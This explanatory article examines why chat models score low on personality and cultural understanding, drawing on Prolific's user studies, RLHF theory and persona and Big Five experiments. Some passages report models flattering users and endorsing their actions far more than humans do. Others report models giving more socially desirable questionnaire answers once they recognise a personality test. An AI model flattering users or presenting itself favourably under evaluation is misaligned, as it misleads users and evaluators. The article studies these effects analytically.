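# Why language models may fail to express personality and cultural understanding: elicitation gaps and training-data limits

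## Low ratings for personality and culture, and three explanations for them

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained to hold conversations and help with tasks. In 2025 the research company Prolific had members of the American public use six of them for everyday tasks like planning meals and then rate them. *How Prolific is building the world’s most user-centered LLM leaderboard* (Gordon, 2025) describes the method. People found the models good at the tasks but weaker at showing a personality and understanding the user's background. Two Prolific researchers discussed this pattern in *Are AI Benchmarks Telling The Full Story?* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025), a podcast episode that Prolific sponsored.

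The low ratings have three possible explanations. Planning meals may give a model no occasion to show personality or cultural understanding. The model may be able to show both but lack information about the user. Or training on internet text may have left it without them. The first would call for a better test, the second for a line about the user in the prompt, and the third for a change to how companies train models.

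### What "personality" and "cultural understanding" mean here

Researchers use "personality" in two senses. The first is a character of the assistant's own that a user would recognise from one conversation to the next. For example, the assistant might be dry and blunt about a meal plan on Monday and about a travel plan on Friday. Prolific used this sense when it asked how good the model was at "displaying a distinct and recognizable personality". The second is the ability to portray a character that somebody else describes, for example by writing a diary entry as an anxious, untidy student of nineteen. An instruction to answer as a described person is called a persona prompt. A model can follow persona prompts very well and still have no memorable manner without one.

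Cultural understanding has at least three parts. The simplest is knowing facts and norms, such as where in Singapore the Merlion statue stands. Another is matching values, such as answering as people in a given country would when asked whether men make better business executives than women. Both examples come from *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025), a critique of how researchers measure culture. The third part, which tests most easily miss, is noticing when culture matters. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, what colour a pumpkin is. They asked in Japanese, and it answered "orange", although it knew that pumpkins in Japan are green and said so when the question mentioned Japan.

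*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour et al., 2026) found that researchers in this field use "awareness", "sensitivity" and "competence" interchangeably, sometimes within a single paper, and proposed a fixed meaning for each. Its example is a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. Awareness is knowing that Japanese workplaces value formality. Sensitivity concerns how the model frames that knowledge. If the model states it as a universal rule, without mentioning differences between regions, generations and firms, an accurate fact acts as a stereotype. Competence is adapting the help as the user reveals more over several turns.

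Prolific's three follow-up questions on culture, as Gordon lists them, cover shared values, recognising when the user's perspective was relevant, and freedom from stereotypes. None covers factual accuracy, so a model could answer every question about the world's festivals correctly and still get low ratings from these raters.

### How a chat model is made, and what a prompt can change

In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, mostly from the internet. The resulting base model continues whatever document it is given, such as the opening of a Nigerian recipe blog or a forum quarrel. To predict the text well, it has to write like the document's apparent author.

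Everything after that is assistant training, also called post-training, which turns the base model into a chat model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes three common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns from their preferences to score answers, and the chat model learns to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation has the same objective but trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. Companies also use preferences from other AI models and add safety training.

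The mathematics of RLHF shows how this could flatten a personality. The standard objective rewards a high score and penalises drift from the base model, and the best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the score, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a wry one, and the plain one scores higher by just 0.1. With $\beta = 10$, the trained model gives the plain answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 50$, it does so more than 99% of the time, so a slight preference among raters becomes nearly uniform behavior. Real training only approximates this optimum, but it pushes in the same direction. The formula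 multiplies probabilities the base model already assigns, so in the ideal case RLHF can only select among answers the base model could have given.

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but it changes the text that the model continues from, which can have a large effect on the output. A chat model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt doesn't describe the user or assign the model a character. Dierking and colleagues describe an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products by default and should switch once it learns that the user is vegan. Cultural prompting means naming a country or culture in the prompt so that the model answers as, or for, someone from there.

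A prompt can't call up material that the model never learned. A user can paste in a description of a local custom, but then the user is supplying the missing material, and the model won't have it in the next conversation.

### Two borrowed instruments

To measure personality, researchers mostly use the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A person rates how well a series of short statements describes them, and the ratings add up to a score on each trait. Researchers can give a model the same statements. Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* describes a validated test of this kind, which a team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind used to measure and influence the traits of 18 models. However, Big Five scores don't measure how distinctive a model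 is. A model that scores very high on agreeableness and very low on neuroticism has a clear profile, but a user may well feel that it has no personality at all.

For values, the usual human benchmark is the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has repeatedly asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics, work and gender roles. Researchers ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those from a given country. *CultureMINE* (2026), a review of datasets and methods, distinguishes predicting how a country's people would answer a survey from behaving in a way that agrees with their values, two abilities that are easily confused. The World Values Survey measures the first much more directly than the second.

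It is also limited because some questions on taboo subjects aren't asked in certain countries. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* objects more broadly that the checklist approach reduces culture to static stereotypes and ignores how much it depends on context. A narrower problem is that a national distribution doesn't describe an individual, so a model could reproduce Turkey's answers exactly and still misjudge the particular Turkish user who wants help with a letter.

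### The explanations as testable claims

According to the task explanation, the same model, with the same information about the user, will show personality or cultural understanding when a task requires it. An email to a hiring manager about a late reply, for example, gives the model little opportunity to show either. If the model still doesn't show the quality in a task that clearly requires it, this explanation is wrong, at least for that quality.

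According to the unknown-user explanation, the model can fit its answers to a person's background but lacks the information to do so. This can be tested by supplying the information, as Veselovsky and colleagues did by adding a sentence of the form "I live in [X]". They use the term "explicit–implicit localization gap" for the difference between performance with such context and performance when the language of the question is the only clue. This explanation accounts for low ratings for culture better than low ratings for personality, since an assistant could have a recognisable character without knowing anything about the user.

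If either explanation is right, the problem is an elicitation gap, a difference between what a model does by default and what it can do when the task or prompt calls for it. In the strict form of the training explanation, the problem is instead a training-data limit, a failure that no prompt can repair because the needed material was absent, rare or distorted in the training text. But training on internet text could cause the failure in three quite different ways, which need separate tests.

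One explanation is that the training data lacks the relevant text. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami et al., 2026) argues that most work on cultural alignment rests on an incomplete assumption, that the knowledge is already in the model and just needs eliciting. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), which covers 13 locales and roughly 80 models, found that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often a weak command of the language, with the cultural knowledge largely intact. A bad answer in Bengali is therefore poor evidence that the training data contained too little about Bengal.

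Another explanation is that the training data contains the relevant writing, but training averages it. *Today's AI Talks Like “Nobody.” New Research Gives It Real Personality* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that training on the combined writing of millions of authors makes models converge on a narrow, agreeable, mildly positive voice, "language from nobody". This claim is weak as stated. A base model that continues a forum quarrel is not writing in an average voice, so averaging can at most explain what happens when the prompt doesn't suggest a particular kind of author. The average voice of the internet is also hardly "agreeable and mildly positive". A more careful version of the claim is that a prompt can get a model to write like "an extravert", but can't easily set an exact position on many traits at once.

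The last explanation is that models acquire the quality in pretraining and assistant training then hides it. This is a fourth candidate, since the cause would not be internet text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) make the general claim in their title, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers suggestive evidence. After assistant training, larger models write less varied text than smaller ones, but larger base models are no less varied than smaller base models.

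It also falls between the two kinds of failure. Dierking and colleagues distinguish "default collapse", in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from a loss of "steerability", in which explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. If only the default has changed, training has caused an elicitation gap, and a prompt will bring the quality back. Prompts may fail if steerability is also lost, even when the pretraining text contained everything needed.

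Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a user in rural Bangladesh might ask in English for a wedding toast. The request doesn't indicate the country, and assistant training has made a cheerful American toast the most likely answer. Even if the user mentions the village, the model may know little about weddings there. So if adding one sentence to the prompt closes half the gap in an experiment, that doesn't rule out the other explanations. If the sentence has no effect, that may only mean that another problem also needs fixing.

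The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation alone accounted for the low ratings. Steering, in the fourth row, means changing a model's output by altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) without retraining it.

| What one does | Task never calls for it | User is unknown | Text is missing | Text is averaged | Assistant training hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
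| Change the task so that it demands the quality | Quality appears | Little change, unless the task reveals the user | Still fails | Broad character types appear, fine differences don't | Appears if only the default moved |
| Supply the user's background | Little change | Answers fit the user | Vague, stereotyped or invented detail | Fits the group better than the person | Helps if only the default moved |
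| Compare base model with chat model | Both manage when the text calls for it | Both miss without a cue | Both lack it | Both bland without a cue | Base model shows more |
| Steer the model | Works | Works, even without the user's details | Little to amplify | Works for broad traits | Works, unless training erased the quality |
| Add training data | No new ability | Little gain while the user stays unknown | Large gain | Gain only if the text is tied to kinds of author | More pretraining text doesn't help; different assistant training does |

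The methods in these rows differ considerably in how much they can establish. Comparing a base model with its chat version is the most direct way to isolate the effect of assistant training, but a fair comparison is difficult because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Successful steering is evidence against the missing-text explanation, since the model must already have contained something to amplify, but it doesn't show what had kept the model from expressing it.

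A failed prompt alone doesn't reveal why the model failed, so Dierking and colleagues also ask the model to pick which of two answers expresses a given outlook. The failure is a "won't" if the model can recognise the right answer but doesn't give it when told to, and a "can't" if the model can't recognise it. Not every "can't" failure comes from the pretraining text. Their models followed both sides of a value disagreement well at the start, but became worse at recognising the opposing side's answer as the researchers trained them toward one side.

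### Whether a weak personality is a fault

All of this assumes that something has gone wrong, but for personality that may not be true. Prolific asked how good the model was at displaying a distinct personality, so a user who wanted a plain, neutral tool, and got one, could honestly give it a low mark. Some developers also aim for neutrality. Dierking and colleagues worry about narrow defaults but accept that one can be a useful fallback when the model lacks context, provided that users can override it.

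Some evidence suggests that charm has drawbacks. *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic…* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports that such training makes models less reliable and more inclined to flatter. In more than 100,000 human comparisons of models, Prolific found that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1. That ratio is limited evidence about personality, because flattery is only one kind of manner, and a rather bad one, and people who dislike a fawning assistant may still enjoy a funny one.

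The defence from neutrality is much weaker for culture. An assistant can be just as good without jokes or strong opinions, but any description it gives of a pumpkin, a wedding or a proper apology assumes somebody's customs. When GPT-4o told a Japanese speaker that pumpkins are orange, it gave an American answer, and the user had no way to tell that the model had chosen one culture's answer over another's.

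## What users' ratings of everyday conversations show

The low ratings come from a pilot study that Prolific published in April 2025. The company recruited 514 people to match the US population and gave each person six tasks, each with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Participants didn't know which model they were using and had to exchange at least four messages with it before rating it.

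The tasks were to draft a follow-up email after a job interview, plan a week of meals around a food intolerance, plan a European city break, get a plain explanation of day trading, find a birthday gift for a friend and choose a gadget to buy. Gordon explains that Prolific based the tasks on research into what people most often ask chat models to do.

After each task, participants rated the model from 1 to 7 on helpfulness, communication, understanding, adaptiveness, trustworthiness, personality and culture. The question about a "distinct and recognizable" personality had follow-ups on how consistent and well-defined that personality was, and on whether the model met the user's expectations of honesty, empathy or fairness. For culture, participants rated how well they felt the model "understood your background and culture in its responses".

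Prolific then adjusted the results to represent the whole country. For each language model and question, it fitted a statistical model that predicted a person's rating from their age, sex, ethnicity, education, politics and type of area, and weighted the predictions by the number of Americans in each combination of these groups. At least 350 of the 864 combinations had no participants, so Prolific extrapolated their scores from people who were similar in some respects. It also left out participants who gave their ethnicity or gender as "Other", because it lacked population data for them. This removes some of the people whose answers to a question about the user's background would be most informative, though it hardly matters for a question about helpfulness.

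Even a weighted sample can differ from the public. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares Prolific participants with a sample from the polling company Ipsos. After weighting, the two groups still differed significantly on 82% of the questions in a survey about AI, and the Prolific group saw less risk in it. People who see less risk in AI may also rate it more generously, but that would probably raise all seven ratings, so it wouldn't explain why two of them were lower than the rest.

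It is hard to say how far behind they were. Prolific put the scores on an interactive leaderboard, but its written accounts of the pilot don't include averages by category. *Introducing Prolific's human-centered AI model leaderboard* (Banks, 2025) describes the aims and the partnership with MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) uses the pilot only to develop the questions for a larger study. Neither of them gives the gap between helpfulness and personality or its margin of error, and Gordon's article doesn't either.

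### The December 2025 interview

The finding reached a wider audience through the Machine Learning Street Talk interview with Andrew Gordon and Nora Petrova of Prolific. According to the episode's description, AI is getting smarter but "actually performing worse" on personality, culture and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The description gives no reason for this, so it doesn't show whether Gordon or Petrova favors any of the three explanations.

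The pilot can support "worse" only in the sense of worse than on other measures, not worse than before, because it tested six models at one point in time. To show a decline, researchers would have to put the same questions to users of older and newer models. The description attributes the result to HUMAINE, Prolific's later and larger study, but HUMAINE has no separate score for personality or culture. The pilot scored both but had no questions about sycophancy. Prolific's later data show no decline on sycophancy. In *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers 51 models up to June 2026, the correlation between a model's recency and its sycophancy is about 0.01.

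Prolific, the episode's sponsor, also sells human evaluation, so it benefits commercially if developers believe that automated benchmarks miss something only people can judge. Prolific's *Product Updates* describes leading AI companies using its experts to evaluate their models. The finding may still be right, but it would be easier to trust if the category averages were reported with it.

### Whether the tasks called for personality or culture

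The email task did mention personality. It told participants to keep refining the draft so that it was more aligned with *their* personality, which means that a model with a strong voice of its own would have done the job worse. The other tasks had no obvious use for the assistant's character either. Culture is a different matter, as the task descriptions suggest:

| Task | Whose character matters | Where the user's background could matter |
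|---|---|---|
| Follow-up email | The applicant's | How direct to be with a hiring manager |
| Week of meals | The eater's tastes | Familiar dishes, religious food rules |
| City break | The traveller's pace and interests | Food, places of worship, family links to a country |
| Day trading explained | Hardly anyone's | Religious objections to interest or speculation |
| Birthday gift | The friend's | Customs about what to give and how much to spend |
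| Choosing a gadget | The buyer's habits | Very little |

So the task explanation fits the personality ratings well but the culture ratings less well, because planning a week of meals gives a model many chances to show an understanding of the user's background.

The pilot's data could test this. The 514 participants had about 500 conversations per task, and Prolific kept raw scores for each. If the tasks were the problem, culture ratings should cluster around the middle of the scale for gadgets and spread out for meal plans. The meal-plan ratings need not be higher on average, because a model can also get the culture wrong when a task lets it show cultural understanding.

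The models also had fairly little information about the people they were talking to. Prolific collected its participants' demographic details for the weighting, and Gordon describes no step that passed them on to the models. The models had only what people typed, which would have included food intolerances, budgets and a friend's hobbies. A participant from a Gujarati family in New Jersey might ask for vegetarian meals without lactose, never mention Gujarat, and get a week of pasta and lentil soup. She could reasonably give a low mark for culture. The model could have asked what she usually cooks, so the low mark would partly reflect its failure to identify culture as relevant.

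Prolific reached all six models through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. In their own apps, companies usually add hidden instructions about tone, and some apps store facts about the user. Gordon does not say that the pilot used either. The models' tone may therefore have been plainer, and they may have had less information about participants, than in the companies' apps.

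The pilot provides some evidence against the missing-text explanation. American life is among the best documented subjects on the internet, so if a sample of Americans felt that models didn't understand their background, a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main reason. A shortage could still be the reason for smaller groups, such as Hmong families in Minnesota, whose ratings barely affect a national average.

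### Comparing ratings on different questions

A difference between a model's ratings for helpfulness and personality doesn't by itself show that the model is worse at one of them, because it may be harder to get a high rating for one than for the other. Similarly, if a class averages 70% in French and 60% in maths, we can't conclude that the pupils are worse at maths without knowing how hard the two exams were.

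The personality question was probably harder for participants to answer than the helpfulness question. They could judge helpfulness by looking at the finished email. Judging whether a personality is "recognizable" ideally requires meeting it twice, but each participant met each model once, for a single task. Prolific randomised which model did which task, and the tasks were spread almost evenly across the models, so it is fair to compare Claude's personality score with GPT-4o's. This doesn't help with comparing personality and helpfulness, because all the models' scores on both questions come from the same six tasks.

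A further difficulty is what people do when a question doesn't apply. Gordon's account of the questions includes no "not applicable" option, and on a scale from 1 to 7 the natural way to shrug is to choose 4. Say that a fraction $p$ of conversations give the model no occasion to show personality and get a 4, while the rest get a 6. The average is then

$$4p + 6(1-p) = 6 - 2p$$

Suppose a model scores 6 for personality in conversations that give it occasion to show one, and 4 in those that don't. If 60% of conversations give no occasion, its average is 4.8. A second model that is mediocre all the time, scoring 5 in 80% of its conversations and 4 in the rest, has the same average. The first model needs different tasks and the second needs a better personality, but the average doesn't show which problem a model has. If both always score 6 for helpfulness, both have a gap of 1.2 points between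 helpfulness and personality, although the first model was as good at personality as at helpfulness whenever it had the chance.

These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is easy to fix. A chart of the individual ratings would separate the two models, because the first model's ratings peak at 4 and 6 while the second's bunch around 5. Prolific's scores reduce each distribution to a single number from 0 to 100, which hides the difference. Prolific could also ask people whether their background came up at all before asking how well the model handled it. Another option is to write scenarios that require a model to reveal a trait, as some personality tests for models do.

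### How thirty ratings became four

Each conversation in the pilot produced 30 ratings: the seven main ones, 21 follow-ups, and one each for speed and willingness to use the model again. To find out how many different things people had been judging, Petrova and colleagues used factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between ratings. If people who give high marks for usefulness nearly always give high marks for accuracy too, one underlying opinion, called a factor, may account for both. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the ratings that factor explains. Four factors had eigenvalues above 1, a common cutoff because such factors explain more than a single rating would on its own.

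Versions of the analysis with three and five factors produced impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variation in some ratings. The researchers also tested a five-part scheme based on theory. It gave a correlation of 1.006 between task effectiveness and reasoning, above the maximum possible value of 1. In effect, people weren't distinguishing a model that reasoned well from one that got the job done. The researchers settled on four dimensions as a compromise between the statistics and categories that made sense: task performance and reasoning, interaction fluidity, communication style, and trust, ethics and safety.

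Neither personality nor culture became a separate dimension. The definition of communication style includes personality, alongside language, tone and level of detail. None of the four definitions mentions culture.

The factor analysis suggests that differences between people's personality ratings mostly reflect how much they liked the model in general. It doesn't show that the low personality ratings were an illusion, because it uses correlations, which ignore averages. If everyone rated personality exactly one point below helpfulness, the two ratings would be perfectly correlated and the gap would still be there. The gap could come from the models or from the wording of the question.

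Prolific's later data support this. In *The State of HUMAINE*, one factor explains 65% of the variation across the five judgements people make about a pair of models. Prolific calls this a halo effect, meaning that people mostly give one overall impression under several headings. Someone delighted with her meal plan may well rate the model's personality highly without having thought about it.

### The follow-up: choosing between two models

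For HUMAINE, Prolific replaced the 1-to-7 ratings used in its pilot with comparisons between models. Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, two at a time. Participants picked their own topic, and each message went to both models. After at least three turns, they chose the better model or declared a tie on each of the four dimensions, then picked an overall winner. In *HUMAINE* (2025), the post announcing the results, Prolific argues that comparisons like these are more reliable than abstract ratings on a scale, such as those in its pilot.

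Comparisons have a weakness of their own, however: they can't detect a fault that all the models share. Leaving aside adjustments for the rater's demographic group, the researchers' formula for the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad \eta = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's skill on a given dimension and $\nu$ reflects how readily people declare ties on it. Because only the difference in skill matters, $\eta$ and the leaderboard would stay the same if every model's skill fell by the same amount. HUMAINE therefore can't show whether the 28 models are charming or dull overall, and can neither confirm nor refute the pilot's finding that personality ratings were low.

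The conversations are better evidence of what people talk about when nobody sets the task. GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that sorted them, classed 71.5% as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. Project planning, technical help and decision support together made up about 7%, and the remaining tenth or so fell under twelve other labels, including creative writing and social conversation. The most common subjects were health, sport, technology and cooking. Most of these conversations give an assistant little reason to display a character. The labels are less informative about culture, since a question about what to cook for Eid also counts as information seeking.

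On trust, ethics and safety, people declared a tie in 65% of comparisons, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues think this suggests that free conversation doesn't reliably bring out these qualities, and they recommend scenarios designed to do so. They also mention that the models may have become equally safe, or that safety may be hard to judge in a chat. In its announcement, Prolific adds that the question about trust, ethics and safety may not have applied to many of the conversations.

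It is reasonable to think the same of culture, though HUMAINE never asked about it directly. The tie rates suggest otherwise for personality. On communication style, the dimension that includes personality, people declared ties 17% to 20% of the time, depending on age, compared with 32% to 39% on task performance. People evidently noticed differences in manner in ordinary conversations. Some of those differences will have been in length or layout, and an answer can be clearer without showing more personality. But in *The State of HUMAINE* some people also chose the friendlier answer when it accomplished less, and described winning models in terms such as "more like a person".

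This weakens the strongest form of the task explanation, in which everyday requests leave no room for personality. An answer to a question about back pain will have a particular manner even if the question doesn't require one, and people who see two answers side by side can tell their manners apart. The pilot's participants saw one model at a time, which may have made each model seem blander.

Even HUMAINE's conversations, with a median of six turns, are too short to test whether a personality lasts, and Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't measure this. They add that the four dimensions may leave out humour and empathy, which are a large part of what most people mean by personality.

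### Agreement, liking and cultural fit

In the pilot's follow-up question on shared values, users rated how "aligned with your culture, viewpoint, or values" the model was. A model could score well by understanding where the user comes from or, much more easily, by agreeing with whatever the user said.

People reward agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more convinced that they had been right, yet they trusted and preferred such models. In the HUMAINE data, an answer that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. Most of this effect came from differences between models, and it fell to 12% when Prolific controlled for each model's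 general strength. The remaining effect is small, but it would raise culture ratings. A company that trained its models to score higher on culture might therefore make them more flattering without improving their understanding of any culture.

HUMAINE also found that people's backgrounds predict little about their individual judgements. Prolific puts the combined effect of age, country, education and ethnicity at about 1%. Differences are easier to see among larger groups. In the paper, a model's rank shifted by an average of 2.8 places between age groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. The small figure for ethnicity doesn't prove that models serve all ethnic groups equally well, because participants can only choose between the answers they are shown. If both models plan meals for a kitchen in Ohio, a British Bangladeshi participant can only choose the better of two plans that may not suit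 them.

Both studies also drew their main samples from rich, English-speaking countries. Petrova and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that culture can strongly influence what people prefer. Prolific's current leaderboard page, *HUMAINE*, describes a participant pool that now extends to the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, but the core study remains American and British. If models fit American customs best by default, as GPT-4o's orange pumpkin suggests, the users in these samples should encounter cultural misunderstandings least often.

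## Personality tests, role prompts and behaviour

Most of the pilot's tasks gave an assistant little reason to show a character, so we can't tell from the ratings what the same models would do in a task that called for one. Other researchers have tried to find out by giving models personality questionnaires, assigning them characters to play, and putting those characters in situations where a generous person would act differently from a selfish one.

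The reasoning behind these experiments comes from research on people. Psychologists use the term "trait activation" for the idea that a trait shows in behaviour only when the situation contains cues that call for it. For example, an outgoing person is no louder than anyone else in an exam hall. In the 1990s, this idea offered a possible explanation for a puzzling result from assessment centres, where employers watch job applicants do a series of exercises. The centres' scores predicted later performance at work, even though applicants behaved quite differently from one exercise to the next. Their behaviour might have varied because one exercise called for taking charge and another for listening.

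Personality also affects behaviour more in some situations than in others. When rules or rewards make one action obviously best, almost everyone takes it, whatever their traits. The same trait can also lead to different actions. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), which applies this research to language models, takes up the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1937 argument that different situations can activate the same tendency but produce different words, emotions and decisions. For example, a kind person might comfort one friend and tell another a hard truth. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the point to traits that a prompt assigns, which a role may strengthen, weaken or transform, so an extraverted undertaker shouldn't sound like an extraverted quiz-show host.

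By this account, the pilot's follow-up email was a poor test of an assistant's character, because such emails mostly follow convention. The character should appear more clearly in situations that call for it.

### Questionnaires and flattering answers

Researchers usually begin with a Big Five questionnaire. For each statement, such as "I am the life of the party", either the model writes a number from 1 to 5, or researchers record the probability it assigns to each of the five answers. Some statements count against a trait ("I don't talk a lot"), so researchers reverse those scores before averaging.

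Recent models have fairly similar personality profiles. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that recent models score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, whereas early models like GPT-3 often scored high on darker traits such as narcissism. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, OpenAI's GPT-5 fit the recent pattern, averaging 4.27 for agreeableness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.66 and 3.04 for people. Its extraversion score was 3.10, close to the human 3.18.

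Some of that pleasantness is a response to the test itself. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new session each time so that the model had no access to earlier questions. They then varied the number of questions in a batch. GPT-4's scores changed a great deal:

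| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average shift, 1.20 standard deviations, would take a typical person to about the 88th percentile.

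This is probably because a batch of questions makes the test recognisable. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the prompt stated that this was a Big Five test, a single question shifted the scores about as much as five unlabelled ones. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't just repeating memorised answers. Rewording every question so that agreeing with it indicated less of the trait cut the shift by about half, so a habit of agreeing can't be the whole explanation. Older models shifted less. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2's scores by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98.

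In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, suspects that models pick up the behaviour from human writing and that RLHF then unintentionally reinforces it. His co-researcher Aadesh Salecha thinks the behaviour is very hard to trace to a particular phase of training.

A personality test is a situation that encourages answers that look good. The scores from a long questionnaire describe the model in that situation and are poor evidence of how it will write a meal plan. The single-question scores may not reflect the model's "true" personality either. Four of the five are within 0.4 of the midpoint of the scale, and we would also see this if the model's answers didn't reflect any particular personality.

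### Checking the tests against other evidence

Psychologists don't trust a questionnaire until they have checked it against other measures. In the Cambridge and Google DeepMind project mentioned earlier, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues did this for 18 models (*Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, 2023). They presented each statement separately so that no answer could influence the next. Earlier studies had given models whole questionnaires at once, which skewed the results, according to Gates Cambridge.

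The checks rely on correlations, which can't be calculated if a model always gives the same answers. The researchers therefore ran each test in 1,250 versions, varying the wording of the instructions and adding short biographies, such as one of a person who likes to remodel homes. If the tests work, a model's extraversion score on a 300-item questionnaire should rise and fall with its score on a separate 44-item one. Its correlation with scores for other traits should be lower by at least 0.4 on average. The scores should also correlate with 11 further tests of related qualities at least as strongly as they do in people.

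Larger models with assistant training did best on these checks, while smaller models and base models gave inconsistent answers. The researchers could also set a trait at any of nine levels using prompts built from 104 adjectives, and the differences carried over into social media posts the models wrote.

This is good evidence that models can portray a described character consistently. It is weaker evidence that an assistant has a character of its own, because much of the variety came from the invented biographies. The posts also test style, and a model can write a gloomy post without making gloomy decisions. Gregory Serapio-García warns that a chatbot may describe itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire but behave aggressively in real tasks when given the same prompts.

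### Self-descriptions and decisions

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' self-descriptions predict their decisions. Twelve chat models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered a Big Five questionnaire and a self-control questionnaire, then completed tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

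Research on people predicts that certain traits will be linked to behaviour in these tasks, for example that extraverts will take more risks. In the models, only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the largest models did better. Counting all links, significant or not, 68% ran in the expected direction for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, though only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

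The low figures are weaker evidence against a link between test scores and behaviour than they seem. Studies of people link extraversion to risk-taking by comparing one person with another. Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, and its runs differed only in the random seed, the temperature and the wording of a generic instruction. A slightly higher extraversion score on one run may be noise, in which case there is no reason to expect it to predict how many cards the model turns over.

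Their experiment with persona prompts avoids this problem because the researchers changed the character on purpose. They told models to be agreeable, then used a regression to predict from the answers whether the persona prompt was in use. A self-rated agreeableness score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that it was by about 52 (a coefficient of 3.95, since $e^{3.95} \approx 52$). A sycophancy score one standard deviation higher multiplied them by only 1.03, too little to distinguish from no effect. The sycophancy coefficient depended somewhat on how the persona was phrased, ranging across three phrasings from −0.05 to 0.32, which means 38% higher odds. A persona with strong self-control had no detectable effect on risk-taking under any phrasing.

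However, an agreeable character would not necessarily give way on a moral dilemma. A warm and obliging person may have very firm views about lying. The experiment may therefore have partly measured a mismatch between the trait and the task. Han and colleagues also did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

### Splitting 40 euros

Persona prompts had a much larger effect on decisions about money. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, had 17 open models play the Ultimatum Game. The proposer has €40 and can offer either to split it evenly or to keep €32. The responder can accept or reject the offer, and if it rejects, both players get nothing. Before playing, each model received one of five descriptions of its character. At level 1 the character rarely harmed others and put fairness before personal gain, while at level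 5 it ruthlessly pursued its own interests.

As proposers, the models made fair offers 91% of the time at level 1 and 17% at level 5. Among about 2,000 people in Germany, the rate fell from 90% in the least selfish group to 34% in the most selfish. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which played fewer games, both always split the money evenly at levels 1 and 2 and never did so from level 3 upwards. Yet level 3 describes someone who balances their own interests with other people's, and such a person would presumably split the money evenly at least some of the time.

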